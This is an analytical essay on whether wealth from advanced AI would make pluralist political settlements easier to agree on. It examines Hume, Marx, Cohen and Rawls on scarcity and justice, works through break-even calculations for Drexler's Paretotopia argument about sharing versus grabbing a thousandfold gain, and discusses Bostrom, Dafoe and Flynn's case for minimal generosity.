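# Whether abundance from advanced AI makes pluralist settlements easier to agree on

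## The claim that plenty makes agreement easier

Some writers argue that advanced AI will create so much wealth that people with opposed values will find it much easier to live together. They have in mind systems that could do most human work, including scientific research, and multiply the world's output many times over. Religious traditionalists, secular liberals, environmentalists and people who want to settle other stars could then each get most of what they want, they think. Nearly all of them could agree to a pluralist settlement, in which people live under a few common rules while still disagreeing about whose way of life is best.

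The engineer Eric Drexler gave the idea its best-known form. In his 2018 conference talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he asked what would happen if humanity had a thousand times its present resources, and his 2024 essay of the same title turns the question into a simple model. He calls reachable futures that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present "Paretotopia". The underlying idea is much older than AI. David Hume and Karl Marx both held that enough abundance would make property rules unnecessary, and later philosophers' objections to them apply surprisingly well to the new version.

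### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI will make total resources many times larger.
2. Extra resources matter less and less to those who already have many.
3. So each group can get most of what it wants from a share of the total, even if its rivals hold the rest.
4. So nearly every group will prefer a shared thin framework to a fight over the whole.

Two flatmates with one parking space have a zero-sum dispute, because when one parks there the other cannot. If the landlord paves part of the garden to make a second space, the situation becomes positive-sum, because both can gain together. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The second space is one unless losing part of the garden leaves either flatmate worse off overall.

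But growth alone doesn't produce agreement, because the larger total still has to be divided, and whatever one side takes, the other loses. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2. A pay rise of £1,000 matters much more to a cleaner on £20,000 than to a surgeon on £200,000. The usual model of this is logarithmic utility, which assumes that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. The value of an extra pound is then inversely proportional to the pounds someone already has, so the cleaner gains about ten times as much from the rise as the surgeon.

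If wants level off like this, half of an enormous total can be nearly as good as all of it, which is premise 3. A family that gets a six-bedroom house instead of a twelve-bedroom one loses less than half of what it wanted from a house.

Premise 4 introduces the thin framework, a small set of common rules that lets groups live differently without agreeing on which way is best. Residents of an apartment block, for example, pay for the roof, keep quiet after eleven and stay out of each other's flats, but they don't have to approve of their neighbors' diets or religions. Robert Nozick's "framework for utopia", in which many communities live under one set of rules, is the most famous version in philosophy. The alternative to a thin framework is to fight for everything. Two siblings who inherit a house and cannot stand each other will usually still sell it and split the money, because a lawsuit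 would cost them both and either could lose. Tomasik (2013) argues more generally in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values who compete for power may each do better on average by compromising than by gambling on winning everything. Plenty should make compromise even more attractive, since the loser of a fight would forfeit a fortune and the winner would gain only a second fortune that he hardly needs.

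*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of hopes for the world after human-level AI, lists further conditions for that comparison to hold. Power must stay spread widely enough that nobody can impose an outcome. Attacks must not require so few resources that people gain by raiding those who cooperate. And forecasts of plenty must be credible enough for people to act on them before the wealth exists. None of these conditions follows from the first three premises, so step 4 adds an assumption about power and trust to the earlier one about what people want.

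### Five kinds of value

The bet about what people want is itself less simple than premise 2 makes it look, because wants behave very differently as resources grow.

The argument is strongest for resource-satiable values, which a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost completely. A couple who want a warm house, good doctors and time with their grandchildren can have nearly all of that for a finite sum, and another billion would change little. Many communal wants are probably satiable too, such as a village's wish for its own school and chapel.

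Linear values are the opposite case. Someone who gives to a vaccination charity may care about the ten-thousandth child exactly as much as the first, so twice the money is always twice as good. Linear values can also be self-interested. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, imagine people who want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or who want to own galaxies as collector's items. They also argue that wealth pushes people towards such wants, because once people have met the needs for which extra money quickly loses value, they spend the rest where it loses value most slowly. Premise 2 could therefore be true of people today but false once they are a million times richer.

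People with linear values can still have reason to agree. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives an example in which everyone values a private good (simulations of themselves) a thousand times more than a good that all of them share. If each person spends alone, each buys only the private good. If they all pool their resources, each gets a million times as much of the shared good and ends up a thousand times better off by their own values. This is a moral trade, an exchange in which parties with different moral views each get an outcome that is better by their own view. But the gain comes from the number of people and from their all valuing the same good. Making everyone ten times richer would not change how much better pooling is than spending alone, so abundance is not the reason these people agree.

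A positional good is one whose value depends on having more than others or ranking above them. If every runner in a race gets better shoes, there is still only one winner. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a person who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has.

Sacred values are commitments that people refuse to trade for money or other material benefit. A widow, for example, may refuse to sell her husband's grave to a developer at any price. When two groups claim the same holy site, the standard proposal is a lottery, but *Mapping Positive Visions* notes that advocates have not worked out how to run or enforce one.

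The last kind of preference is about how other people live, even when their choices don't affect one's own life. A man who wants every shop in town shut on Sundays does not have a shortage that abundance could fix. Abundance may even make things worse for him, because his neighbours can then afford more of what he objects to.

Ordinary quarrels mix these kinds of wants. Parents fighting over a school may want smaller classes, a higher ranking than the school across town, and lessons that teach their religious beliefs as truth to other people's children. A bigger budget satisfies only the first of these wants.

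### Hume, Marx and the technological fix

In *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume makes an extreme version of the argument. He supposes that nature gives everyone, without any labour, whatever their "most voracious appetites" could want. He thinks the other social virtues would flourish, but nobody would ever have dreamt of justice, by which he mainly means rules of property. Justice would be "totally USELESS" because there is no point in calling a thing mine if I can easily replace it with another just as good when someone takes it.

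Hume offered some evidence as well as a thought experiment. Nobody owns the air, and in fertile countries with few inhabitants people treat land the same way. In some places they have owned wells and left the land in common, because water was scarce and land was not. Property rules seem to depend on scarcity. Hume had already made the argument in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, in the part that circulates as *Justice and Property*. He concluded there that duties of justice cannot be eternal truths of reason if a change in people's temper and circumstances would alter them so completely. In the *Enquiry*, he also gives an early form of premise 2, saying that any departure from equal shares takes more satisfaction from the poor than it adds to the rich.

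Hume's argument depends heavily on the replacement I pick up being "equally valuable". That is possible for an apple, but not for a particular shrine or for first place. Hume also treats plenty and goodwill as separate suppositions, and Premise 1 assumes only plenty. If people loved their neighbours as themselves, he argues, justice would lapse even with goods as scarce as they are now. He notes that the poets who described a golden age included both rivers of wine and milk and hearts without avarice, ambition or cruelty, and that they did not think the rivers were the chief advantage.

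Marx hoped for the same result at the end of a historical process. *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his 1875 notes on a programme drafted by German socialists, describes two phases of communist society. In the first, the workers own the means of production together, and each draws from the common stock goods that took as much labour to make as he has put in, after deductions for schools, health services, reserves and those who cannot work. Marx thought this was an advance on capitalism but still defective, because it measures unlike people by one standard. A strong worker receives more than a weak one, and a worker with several children receives no more than a worker with none. He called this kind of equality "bourgeois right" and thought every system of rights had the same fault.

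Marx wrote that society can leave bourgeois right behind only in a higher phase, when the springs of cooperative wealth "flow more abundantly". Society can then adopt the principle "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!" This resembles Hume's argument, but abundance is only one of Marx's three conditions. People must also have escaped their enslavement to the division of labour, and work must have become "life's prime want", something they would choose to do anyway. Marx expected people's motives to change along with the quantity of goods.

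The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Marx's communism depended almost entirely on abundance. He published the argument in 1990 and, as Lizarraga (2013) records, revised it for a 1995 book. Kandiyali quotes the main passages in *What Makes Communism Possible?* Cohen asked how everyone could work as they pleased and take what they needed, with nobody forcing them, and still leave enough to go round. He found in Marx a "technological fix", an abundance so complete that the material interests of differently gifted people no longer conflict and the question of who gets what at whose expense never arises. Cohen rejected this answer as "pre-green" and said there would never be enough to spare everyone from giving up or revising wants because of what others want. He urged socialists to rely instead on a freely accepted duty of equality.

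Believers in AI abundance can fairly answer the ecological part of Cohen's complaint. He was thinking of one planet and of technology he could foresee, and much cheaper clean energy or resources from beyond Earth would push the limits back a long way. The rest of the complaint is harder to meet. Cohen's test was whether anyone would still have to revise a want because of other people. No finite quantity of resources passes that test for a linear value, and no quantity at all passes it for the wish to come first. The word "fix" also implies that Marx reached for technology to avoid difficult questions about justice. Kandiyali finds that accusation tendentious, but even if it is, it points to a real weakness. People who count on plenty to settle who gets what have no principle to fall back on if the plenty comes late or reaches only some of them.

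Kandiyali has two further objections to a communism that rests on limitless goods. The first is that children, the old and the sick need care, which goods alone do not provide. Women have done most of this work, and Kandiyali sees no serious prospect of a technological fix for it. Advanced AI makes that judgement less secure, though many people may still want care from a human being, and the hours people have to give do not increase with output. The second objection comes from John Rawls, the American political philosopher, who thought that a life of doing as one pleases, unaware of anyone else's claims, would be undesirable even if it were possible. In *We Cease to Be Mere Fragments*, Kandiyali and O'Neill (2025) reply that Rawls misread Marx. On Kandiyali's own reading, people in the higher phase of communism fulfil themselves by providing what others need, and productive power has to be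 reasonably high but not immense. If that is right, Marx offers little support for the abundance argument, because he relied mostly on a change in motives.

### What plenty leaves in place

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls adopted Hume's account of when people need justice. He said he was adding nothing essential to it, but he usefully sorted the conditions into two groups. The objective circumstances are that people share a territory, have roughly comparable strength, are all vulnerable to attack, and face moderate scarcity, with enough for cooperation to benefit them but too little to meet every demand. The subjective circumstances are that people have different plans of life and press conflicting claims on behalf of ends they think worthy, which may be unselfish. Their knowledge is also incomplete, and anxiety and bias distort their judgement, so they differ in religion, philosophy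 and politics as well.

Growth, however large, directly changes only one of these conditions, scarcity. It does not give everyone the same plan of life, and a rich person can be as biased as a poor one. AI might also upset the rough equality of strength if a few people control the most capable systems. Hume wrote that if we lived among rational creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not bind us and they could own nothing. On his account, overwhelming power suspends justice as overwhelming plenty does, and AI could conceivably bring either.

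A defender of the abundance argument can find some support in Rawls. In his short formula, questions of justice arise when people make conflicting claims to the division of social advantages under moderate scarcity. By that definition, ending scarcity would remove the occasion for justice. But the formula is about dividing things, and two families at odds over whether a daughter may marry outside the faith have nothing to divide. Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism* (1993) starts, in the passage Kandiyali quotes, from a problem that does not involve scarcity, which is how a society can stay just and stable when its citizens hold religious and moral doctrines that cannot be reconciled.

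### Gaining, agreeing and keeping the agreement

The claim that everyone will agree needs more support than the claim that everyone gains, and the claim that the agreement will last needs more support still.

The claim that abundance benefits everyone is the most secure. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) lists material abundance among the "societal primary goods", things worth having whatever future a society is aiming at, and for most purposes that seems right. But everyone benefits only if the division leaves nobody out and people judge their position by what they themselves have. Someone who wants the shops shut, for example, may be ten times richer and still think the world has got worse if they stay open.

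People who would all gain from a settlement can still disagree about how to divide the gain. The two siblings will both have more money after the house is sold, but they may spend years arguing over whether the split should be equal or sixty to forty, because one of them nursed their mother. People can also dispute the common rules. *Mapping Positive Visions* points to religious education and family practices, where people disagree about whether an outsider who steps in is protecting an individual or trampling on a community. Someone who believes that the sect next door is harming its children will not regard non-interference as a minimal rule, and making both sides richer does not resolve that disagreement.

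Whether an agreement lasts depends partly on how people's wants change afterwards. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example using Nash bargaining, a standard model in which the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. People whose wants are mostly modest might get nearly everything they care about if they bargained now. If they bargained after growing very rich, their remaining wants would be linear in resources, and no deal could satisfy them with so few resources. *Mapping Positive Visions* raises a related worry about groups whose ambitions have no limit. While there are resources to spare, these groups have good reason to trade with their neighbours and leave them in peace. Eventually their expansion reaches the resources that the contented groups live on, in the extreme case the physical space, and by then there is no surplus left to trade.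 The contented groups will then need somebody strong enough to hold the others to the original terms.

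## Drexler's Paretotopia: dividing a thousandfold gain

Drexler begins with the case that looks worst for agreement, in which two parties want the same resources and the supply is fixed. He then increases the supply and asks how that changes their reasons for fighting. Nearly everything he says concerns the first three premises and the choice between sharing and fighting, and he says much less about the common rules the parties would live under afterwards.

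### From a fixed stock to a thousandfold gain

Suppose A and B each hold half of one unit of resources. While the total stays at one unit, A can gain only what B loses. This holds even if utility is logarithmic, as Drexler notes in his 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. If A goes from 50% to 90%, A has 1.8 times as much as before and B has a fifth as much. Using natural logarithms, A's utility rises by 0.59 and B's falls by 1.61. Total utility falls, but A comes out ahead and so still has a reason to try it.

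If the total grows by 50%, to 1.5 units, an equal split gives each party 0.75, and both are better off. But if A takes 90%, A has 1.35 and B has 0.15, less than a third of what B started with. Drexler thinks the temptation to be greedy is still strong at this scale, and B has good reason to fear it.

After a thousandfold expansion, an equal split gives each party 500 units, a thousand times what it had. If A takes 90%, B still gets 100 units, 200 times its starting amount. In the 2018 talk, Drexler points out that two greedy outcomes on his graph have changed places: A taking 90% of everything, and A taking all the growth and leaving B with its original 0.5 units. After a 50% expansion, taking 90% is greedier because it leaves B with less than it started with, but after a thousandfold expansion it is much less greedy than taking all the growth. The two outcomes are equal at g = 5, where a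 tenth of the total is the 0.5 units B began with. Above that point, B ends up richer than before even if A takes 90%, so this part of the argument holds for gains far smaller than a thousandfold.

Drexler expects growth on this scale because AI will automate research and development, including research on AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. He puts ordinary world growth at about 3.5% a year. At that rate a 50% gain takes about twelve years and a thousandfold gain takes two centuries, so no government has ever had to plan for one. He thinks AI could bring a thousandfold gain within the period that decision-makers consider.

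*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Drexler for the idea that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. It also points to a forthcoming paper by Jens Jørund Tyssedal, *The mirage of abundance*, on why AI cannot end scarcity. But Drexler's model doesn't need scarcity to end, because he claims only that the parties will have less reason to fight over the division.

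Drexler finally considers the risk of trying to take too much. A party that goes for 90% provokes more opposition than one that asks for a fair share, and it may lose. "Greed brings risk," he says in the talk. He concludes that a party that accounts for this risk should expect to lose by trying to take everything, so its best policy is to aim for something that looks at least reasonably fair to the others.

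### What a grab is worth

Under the logarithmic utility function Drexler uses, going from 50% to 90% of the total adds ln 1.8, or 0.59, to utility, whatever the total is. This conflicts with his essay's claim that the difference is a strong incentive for greed after a 50% expansion but relatively small after a thousandfold one.

His statement is true only with the word "relatively", because the prize for greed shrinks only in comparison with the gain from growth. A party that accepts an equal split gains ln g over its starting point, which is 0.41 when g is 1.5 and 6.91 when g is 1,000. A successful grab adds 0.59 in both cases, which is more than the whole gain from sharing in the first case and less than a tenth of it in the second. Whether the smaller relative prize should stop anyone from grabbing depends on whether a grab puts the gain from growth at risk.

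The break-even probability is the chance of success at which grabbing is as good as accepting half. A party that cares only about its own expected utility should grab if its chances are better than that and share if they are worse, so a higher break-even probability favors peace.

In the first case, a failed grab forfeits the expansion and leaves the grabber with the 0.5 it began with. Relative to that starting point, an equal share is worth ln g, a successful grab is worth ln(1.8g), and a failed one is worth nothing. If p is the chance of success, grabbing and sharing are equally good when p × ln(1.8g) = ln g, so p = ln g / ln(1.8g). The break-even probability is 41% for a 50% expansion and 92% for a thousandfold one. A party with a 60% chance of success would therefore do better to grab under the smaller expansion but share under the larger one, so abundance favors sharing in this case,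 as Drexler hopes.

Now suppose that the expansion happens anyway and the only penalty for a failed grab is ending up with the smaller share, 10%. Half the total is five times that share and 90% is nine times it, so p = ln 5 / ln 9, or 73%. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the total, so a party with an 80% chance of success should grab whether the total has grown by half, a thousandfold or a millionfold.

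The result might hold only for logarithmic utility, so other utility functions are worth testing. For linear values, utility equals resources. For resource-satiable values, a convenient formula is u = x/(x + 1), where x is the party's holding. One unit gives 50% of the maximum satisfaction, nine units give 90% and 99 units give 99%. A standard family of curves covers the range between these extremes and beyond the logarithm. Economists describe these curves by an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. The higher the index, the faster extra wealth loses its value. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people usually have an index above 1 and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4.

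Break-even probability of a grab for 90%:

| Kind of utility | Failure forfeits the expansion, g = 1.5 | Failure forfeits the expansion, g = 1,000 | Loser keeps 10%, g = 1.5 | Loser keeps 10%, g = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| Logarithmic | 41% | 92% | 73% | 73% |
| Risk aversion of 1.4 | 46% | 99% | 81% | 81% |
| Satiable, x/(x + 1) | 39% | 99.9% | 67% | 90% |

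If a failed grab means losing the expansion, abundance makes grabbing less attractive under every assumption, though not by much for people with linear values. Someone who wants as many galaxies as possible should still gamble on a thousandfold gain with a 60% chance of winning.

When the loser keeps 10%, abundance makes no difference in the first three rows. With risk aversion of 1.4, the prize for a successful grab and the penalty for a failed one shrink in the same proportion as the total grows, so the chance of success a party needs stays at 81%. Only the satiable row changes, rising from 67% to almost exactly 90%, which is the formula's limit as g grows without end.

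Abundance can help with satiable values in another way. On the satiable scale, raising one's share from half to 90% is worth 0.146 after a 50% expansion but only 0.0009 after a thousandfold expansion, more than 160 times less. Any harm from fighting that doesn't shrink as people get richer, such as dead soldiers or a lasting reputation for treachery, will eventually outweigh that gain. A couple who already have a house, doctors and time with their grandchildren won't send a son to war for a second house. This is probably the intuition behind Drexler's argument. It is sound, but it requires wants to level off faster than the logarithm he draws.

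### When fighting destroys the gain

So for most kinds of utility, the argument depends on conflict destroying or forfeiting the gain. Drexler does mention such losses, giving "global destruction" as an example. But he presents the risk of loss as reinforcing an alignment of goals that abundance has already produced, whereas under logarithmic utility nearly all of the alignment comes from that risk.

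How much abundance discourages war depends on what the war would destroy. If war destroys more than about 44% of everything, even a winner who takes 90% of what remains gets less than a peaceful half, so nobody should fight, whether the society is rich or poor. Suppose instead that the loser ends up with a tenth of what it had before. Under logarithmic utility, an attacker then needs a 94% chance of winning to break even with a thousandfold expansion, but already needs 80% with no expansion, so fear of ruin can keep the peace without abundance. Abundance makes the largest difference when a failed grab would lose the growth itself.

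MacAskill (2026) says in a footnote to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, which Forethought published as *Viatopia*, that Drexler makes his case powerfully. As MacAskill restates it, most people should care much more about whether abundance comes about at all than about getting a larger share of it, provided they get some share.

Suppose a government thinks abundance is 90% likely if it cooperates and accepts half. It could instead race and take 90% of whatever results, but racing makes abundance less likely, and if abundance doesn't arrive, everyone stays where they are now. With logarithmic utility, the size of the gain changes whether the government should race. If the gain is thousandfold, racing is worthwhile only if the chance of abundance stays above about 83%, but if the gain is 50%, the chance can fall to 37% before racing stops being worthwhile.

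*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a still stronger version of the argument. If states must cooperate to reach abundance safely, half of the enormous total may be more than the winner of a contest could expect to get. Half of a thousandfold gain is 500 units, while the winner of a fight over the original stock is left with 0.9. Sharing is better under every utility function in the table, including linear, even for a state certain to win, because the argument doesn't assume that extra resources matter less to the rich. But after an expansion of only 50%, a sure winner with no qualms about fighting would still prefer to fight, since 0.9 is more than 0.75. This version therefore depends on abundance but doesn't need premise 2.

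MacAskill and Moorhouse restrict the claim to cases where cooperation leads to abundance, and those cases may be rare. If one country could build the technology by itself, it would not need its rival's help to become a thousand times richer. The best reason to think that racing would lose the gain is that hurried AI development could end in disaster for everyone, including whoever came first. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, argues on this basis that everyone would be better off if all showed restraint than if all accelerated. It concedes that the argument holds only if catastrophe is likely and severe enough to outweigh even a winner-take-all prize, and if decision-makers actually take the danger into account. The second condition depends on psychology and politics, and a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated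 will calculate as if the 10% column applied.

The chance of winning also matters. A commenter on *Drexler on AI Risk*, a review of Drexler's related work on AI services, disputed his view that the risk of being stopped and punished will deter powerful actors from trying to take over the world. The commenter imagined the United States discovering better hardware for neural networks and classifying it. The country could then use its AI with relative impunity even if the software leaked, because nobody else would have the machines to run it. The commenter also asked what would happen if every major power's AI reported that whoever moved first was certain to win.

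No amount of abundance resolves that second question. The fraction ln g / ln(1.8g) gets closer to 100% as g grows but never reaches it, so a party that is certain of success should always grab. The objection is correct, but its importance depends on how often a party could reasonably be certain. The prospect of losing a thousandfold gain should stop governments that are merely confident, putting their chance of success anywhere between 73% and 92%.

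Governments can also be overconfident. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so two sides may go to war because both expect to win. If each thinks it has an 80% chance, at least one is badly mistaken, but both will fight because they are above the 73% threshold. If both believed that a failed grab would forfeit a thousandfold gain, the threshold would be 92%, and they would hold back despite their mistake.

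Fear of what a rival will do, however, makes holding back less attractive. The calculations so far assume that a party that does not grab will get its half. Rendall and colleagues argue that states have historically gone to war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive lead, and such a state, if it does not fight, gets whatever the rival chooses to leave it. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B will seize the entire thousandfold gain and leave A where it started. Holding back is then worth half as much to A, and A's break-even probability falls from 92% to 46%. If A instead expects a victorious B to leave it 10%, the break-even probability falls only to 81%. Much of the calming effect of abundance therefore depends on the assumption that a greedy winner stops at 90%, which is easy to overlook in Drexler's graph.

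### One large step

In a footnote about logarithmic utility, Drexler imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year to spend. In the first scenario, this person can either stay at $100,000 or rise to $200,000. In the second, the person will get either $100 million or $200 million. A logarithmic function treats the two gains as equal because both are a doubling, but Drexler says most people would be far more motivated by the first.

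He is surely right about that, although he offers it as an intuition and cites no experiment. It also helps his case, because 0.59 may then overstate how much the gap between half and 90% of a vast total matters to people. It remains to explain why they feel this way.

One possible explanation is that extra money loses value faster than a logarithm implies. At the US government's figure of 1.4, doubling $100 million is worth only about 6% as much as doubling $100,000, so a single fixed curve accounts for the footnote's observation. But the same curve gives 81% in both of the last two columns of the table, so on this explanation the observation is true but does not by itself make a grab less tempting.

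Drexler prefers another explanation, that the example shows the limits of any utility function that ignores context. The perceived value of an outcome depends on a person's current circumstances. To someone earning $100,000 a year, $100 million and $200 million both look like unimaginable wealth, but someone who already has $100 million may see the difference clearly.

If that is right, however, distance must blur losses as well as gains. For someone who now earns $100,000 a year, a thousandfold expansion would mean $20 million a year with a 10% share, $100 million with half, and $180 million with 90%. Someone who barely cares whether he gets $100 million or $180 million may not be very frightened of ending up with $20 million either. The blurring makes people calmer about the whole division, which is useful in a negotiation, but it deters them from fighting only if a fight would do some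 other harm that they can already see clearly.

Drexler draws a condition from the footnote that he says is important to his argument. The parties must face what is in effect a single decision about a transformative change, rather than a series of small ones.

The break-even formula supports him here. A thousandfold expansion is about seventeen successive expansions of 50%. If A and B consider the whole expansion at once, and a failed grab would forfeit all of it, the break-even probability of winning is 92%. If they consider only the next 50%, and a failed grab would forfeit only that, the break-even probability is 41%, and it is 41% again at the next step. A government with a 60% chance of winning would therefore keep the peace if it considered the whole expansion but attack if it considered only the next step, even though the total growth is the same in both cases.

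This condition is hard to meet because growth usually arrives gradually, while budgets are set every year and elections come every few years. Rendall and colleagues mention sceptics who expect even brilliant ideas to pass slowly through procurement and production, which would spread the gain over many more decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a century's worth of technological progress would more than double average incomes, and that abundant AI and robot labour could raise them much further. A doubling alone gives a break-even probability of 54%, so technological progress without that extra labour would give Drexler's argument little support.

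However, the parties don't have to foresee the full thousandfold gain. If failure forfeits the expansion, a tenfold gain is enough to bring the break-even probability to 80%, and a hundredfold gain brings it to 89%. An economy that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in a decade, and a government that looked only four years ahead would still foresee a sixteenfold gain, which gives 83%. Growth that fast would probably count as a single step for Drexler's purposes even if politicians remained as short-sighted as they are now, but growth at two or three times the present rate would not.

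The condition also affects how long a settlement lasts. If what people value depends on how much they have, then people who agree to an equal split while they are poor will reconsider it when they are rich, and by then the difference between half and 90% may matter to them again. Moorhouse and MacAskill's advice to bargain before wants become linear is consistent with this. A deal made while people are poor would have to keep binding them after they become rich.

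### Fair shares and shared goods

Drexler also claims that abundance reduces concern over competing notions of fairness. There is a good argument for this that he does not spell out. Suppose A starts with 0.9 units of wealth and B with 0.1. One natural principle is that both shares should grow in proportion, and another is that they should end up equal. If total wealth grows by 50%, the two principles are hard to reconcile, because equality gives each party 0.75 and leaves A worse off than before. If it grows a thousandfold, proportional growth makes both a thousand times richer, while equality makes A about 555 times richer and B 5,000 times richer. Each principle now yields a Pareto improvement, so A can accept B's idea of fairness without losing anything it has.

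But abundance also makes room for unfair divisions. If A and B start equal, a 50% expansion leaves both better off only when each gets more than a third of the total. With a thousandfold expansion, each needs only more than 0.05%. A split of 99.9% to 0.1% would make both parties richer, but the one with 0.1% would be unlikely to consider it fair. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related point about markets in a comment on MacAskill's essay. He notes that a world can be Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing, even if it is wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion. Drexler requires "some reasonable division of gains", which has to exclude an enormous number of Pareto improvements. The parties still have to agree on what is reasonable, and if their utility is logarithmic, each cares exactly as much about its percentage as it did before.

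Drexler also expects desires that people can satisfy completely, which the last row of the table covers, and non-rivalrous goods to help. A good is non-rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, as with a song or a mathematical proof. Drexler thinks the growing importance of such goods further weakens the reasons for conflict. That is true if people come to care more about music and less about rivalrous goods such as land. It is less clear if they gain the new goods but care about land as much as before. If A and B will both have a cure for dementia however they divide the land, the cure gives them a reason to compromise about the land only if a war would stop the research.

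Drexler accepts that competition for status limits how far goals can align, and his scheme depends on defences good enough that one side's wealth need not threaten another's security.

He also acknowledges that a model of resources leaves out other causes of conflict. He thinks competition for land lies behind much of the history of war, but that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear have since become causes in their own right. Even if competition for resources vanished completely, its effects "would persist indefinitely". This is a large concession, because it means that abundance could remove the original cause of a hostility without ending the hostility.

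In another footnote, Drexler says that his definition of Paretotopian outcomes ignores the deep disruptions that seem inevitable in any future with very powerful technology. He calls the question of whether people would prefer such a future as a whole to the present "in practice a moot point", presumably because he does not think they will be able to keep the present. A village that loses its trade and its young people to the new economy may have a thousand times its old income and still wish that none of it had happened, but Drexler's model counts it as a winner. He would have to reply that the village is choosing between possible futures, and that in most of them it is better to have the income.

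### Policies waiting for a shove

An argument about incentives affects only those who believe it, so Drexler spends about half of the talk on how governments might come to believe his. In 2018 he thought serious people could not discuss the facts he was relying on. He complained that there was no overlap between the "credible" technologies, which officials were willing to plan for, and the "realistic" ones, which physics and engineering allow.

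Drexler's solution is to discuss milder versions of radical technologies. Officials who would laugh at superintelligent AI services can discuss wide use of high-end AI. Similarly, very cheap solar power can stand in for harnessing energy on the scale of the solar system, and asteroid mining for the resources of other planets. Drexler thinks the milder technologies bring many of the same opportunities and risks, and so call for many of the same policies. People can therefore work out what a fair division would require without first agreeing on how far technology will advance.

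The work would begin in track two diplomacy, unofficial discussion among people who can explore ideas without committing their governments. Participants would draft agreements and plan for contingencies, and they would have to understand the concerns of very different groups in those groups' own terms. Drexler wants policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires could all accept and that would also make the rural poor well off. Governments would file the drafts away as advice for an unlikely event. Drexler predicts that visible progress in AI will then discredit business as usual, and that the drafts will be ready when officials ask what to do instead. By that time everyone should also know that everyone else knows about the better option, which matters because nobody wants to be the only one to stand down.

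The plan is sensible and takes little effort to prepare, but its weakness is timing. The evidence that would convince a government that a thousandfold gain is coming is largely the same evidence that would convince it that a rival is about to take a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk war if the other side's leading AIs were evidently in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Abundance would also become most believable then. The same evidence could therefore lead governments to take up the drafts or to use their weapons, and the break-even probabilities suggest that their choice depends on whether they think they would lose the gain by fighting.

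Advanced AI has entered serious policy discussion, as Drexler hoped, but one of the first large proposals ran against his aims. Rendall and colleagues record that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence.

Drexler has since put more weight on uncertainty and pressure in *AI Prospects*, the newsletter where the 2024 essay appeared. In May 2025 he argued that nobody should bet the future on winning an AI arms race, because the course of AI development and its military uses are too uncertain. That argument concerns the chance of success in the break-even calculation, and it would apply even if there were no abundance to share. Later that month he argued that strategic pressure can help overcome barriers to deals that benefit both sides, so he evidently does not expect the size of the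 gain alone to get everyone to negotiate.

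## Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn: a small share for every easily satisfied value

The break-even calculations give a reason to share with parties that are strong enough to fight. A government considering seizing 90% of everything has to worry about its rival, but has nothing to fear from a few hundred people who want to keep a dying language alive, or from people who pity battery hens. Groups like these get a share only if someone stronger chooses to give them one.

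Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that great wealth would make a little generosity very cheap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his two co-authors, all then at Oxford, looked for policies that superintelligent AI would make more attractive to people of almost any political outlook. They argue that in an extremely rich world the amount of generosity matters much less than it does now, as long as it isn't zero, and they leave open how generous the rich ought to be. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive number.

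### What six doublings would buy

Their main example is an income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive, paid out of 5% of world output. For the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, that comes to $304 trillion a year, which would require total output of about $6,000 trillion. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. The economy would have to grow to about 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or double about six times.

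In 2017, 5% of world output would have given each person between $530 and $840, and a universal income of $40,000 would have cost more than twice world output. After Drexler's thousandfold expansion, that income would cost less than 0.4% of output. Bostrom and colleagues add that a basic income today threatens to reduce the supply of labour, which would matter much less if machines did nearly all the work.

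Over the past century, output per person took about 35 years to double, so six doublings at that rate would take two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence arrives.

The example is slightly too generous, because the $40,000 uses up the whole 5%. The "futuristic-quality healthcare" that Bostrom and colleagues also promise would have to be nearly free or be funded from another budget. Average output per person would be about $800,000 by then, so someone living on the basic income alone would have a twentieth of the average. They might mind that even if all their material needs were met.

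They make the same point about foreign aid. It hardly matters to the world's poor whether a poor state gives away 0.1% of its output or nothing. But if a state became so rich that 0.1% could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, raising its giving from nothing to 0.1% would matter enormously, and raising it further to 10% might matter very little.

### The planner and the hens

Another example is a planner who cares mostly about what consumers want and a little about animals. While the country is poor, she allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. As the country gets richer, she eventually outlaws it. The more she cares about animals, the sooner she does this, and only a planner who doesn't care about them at all never does.

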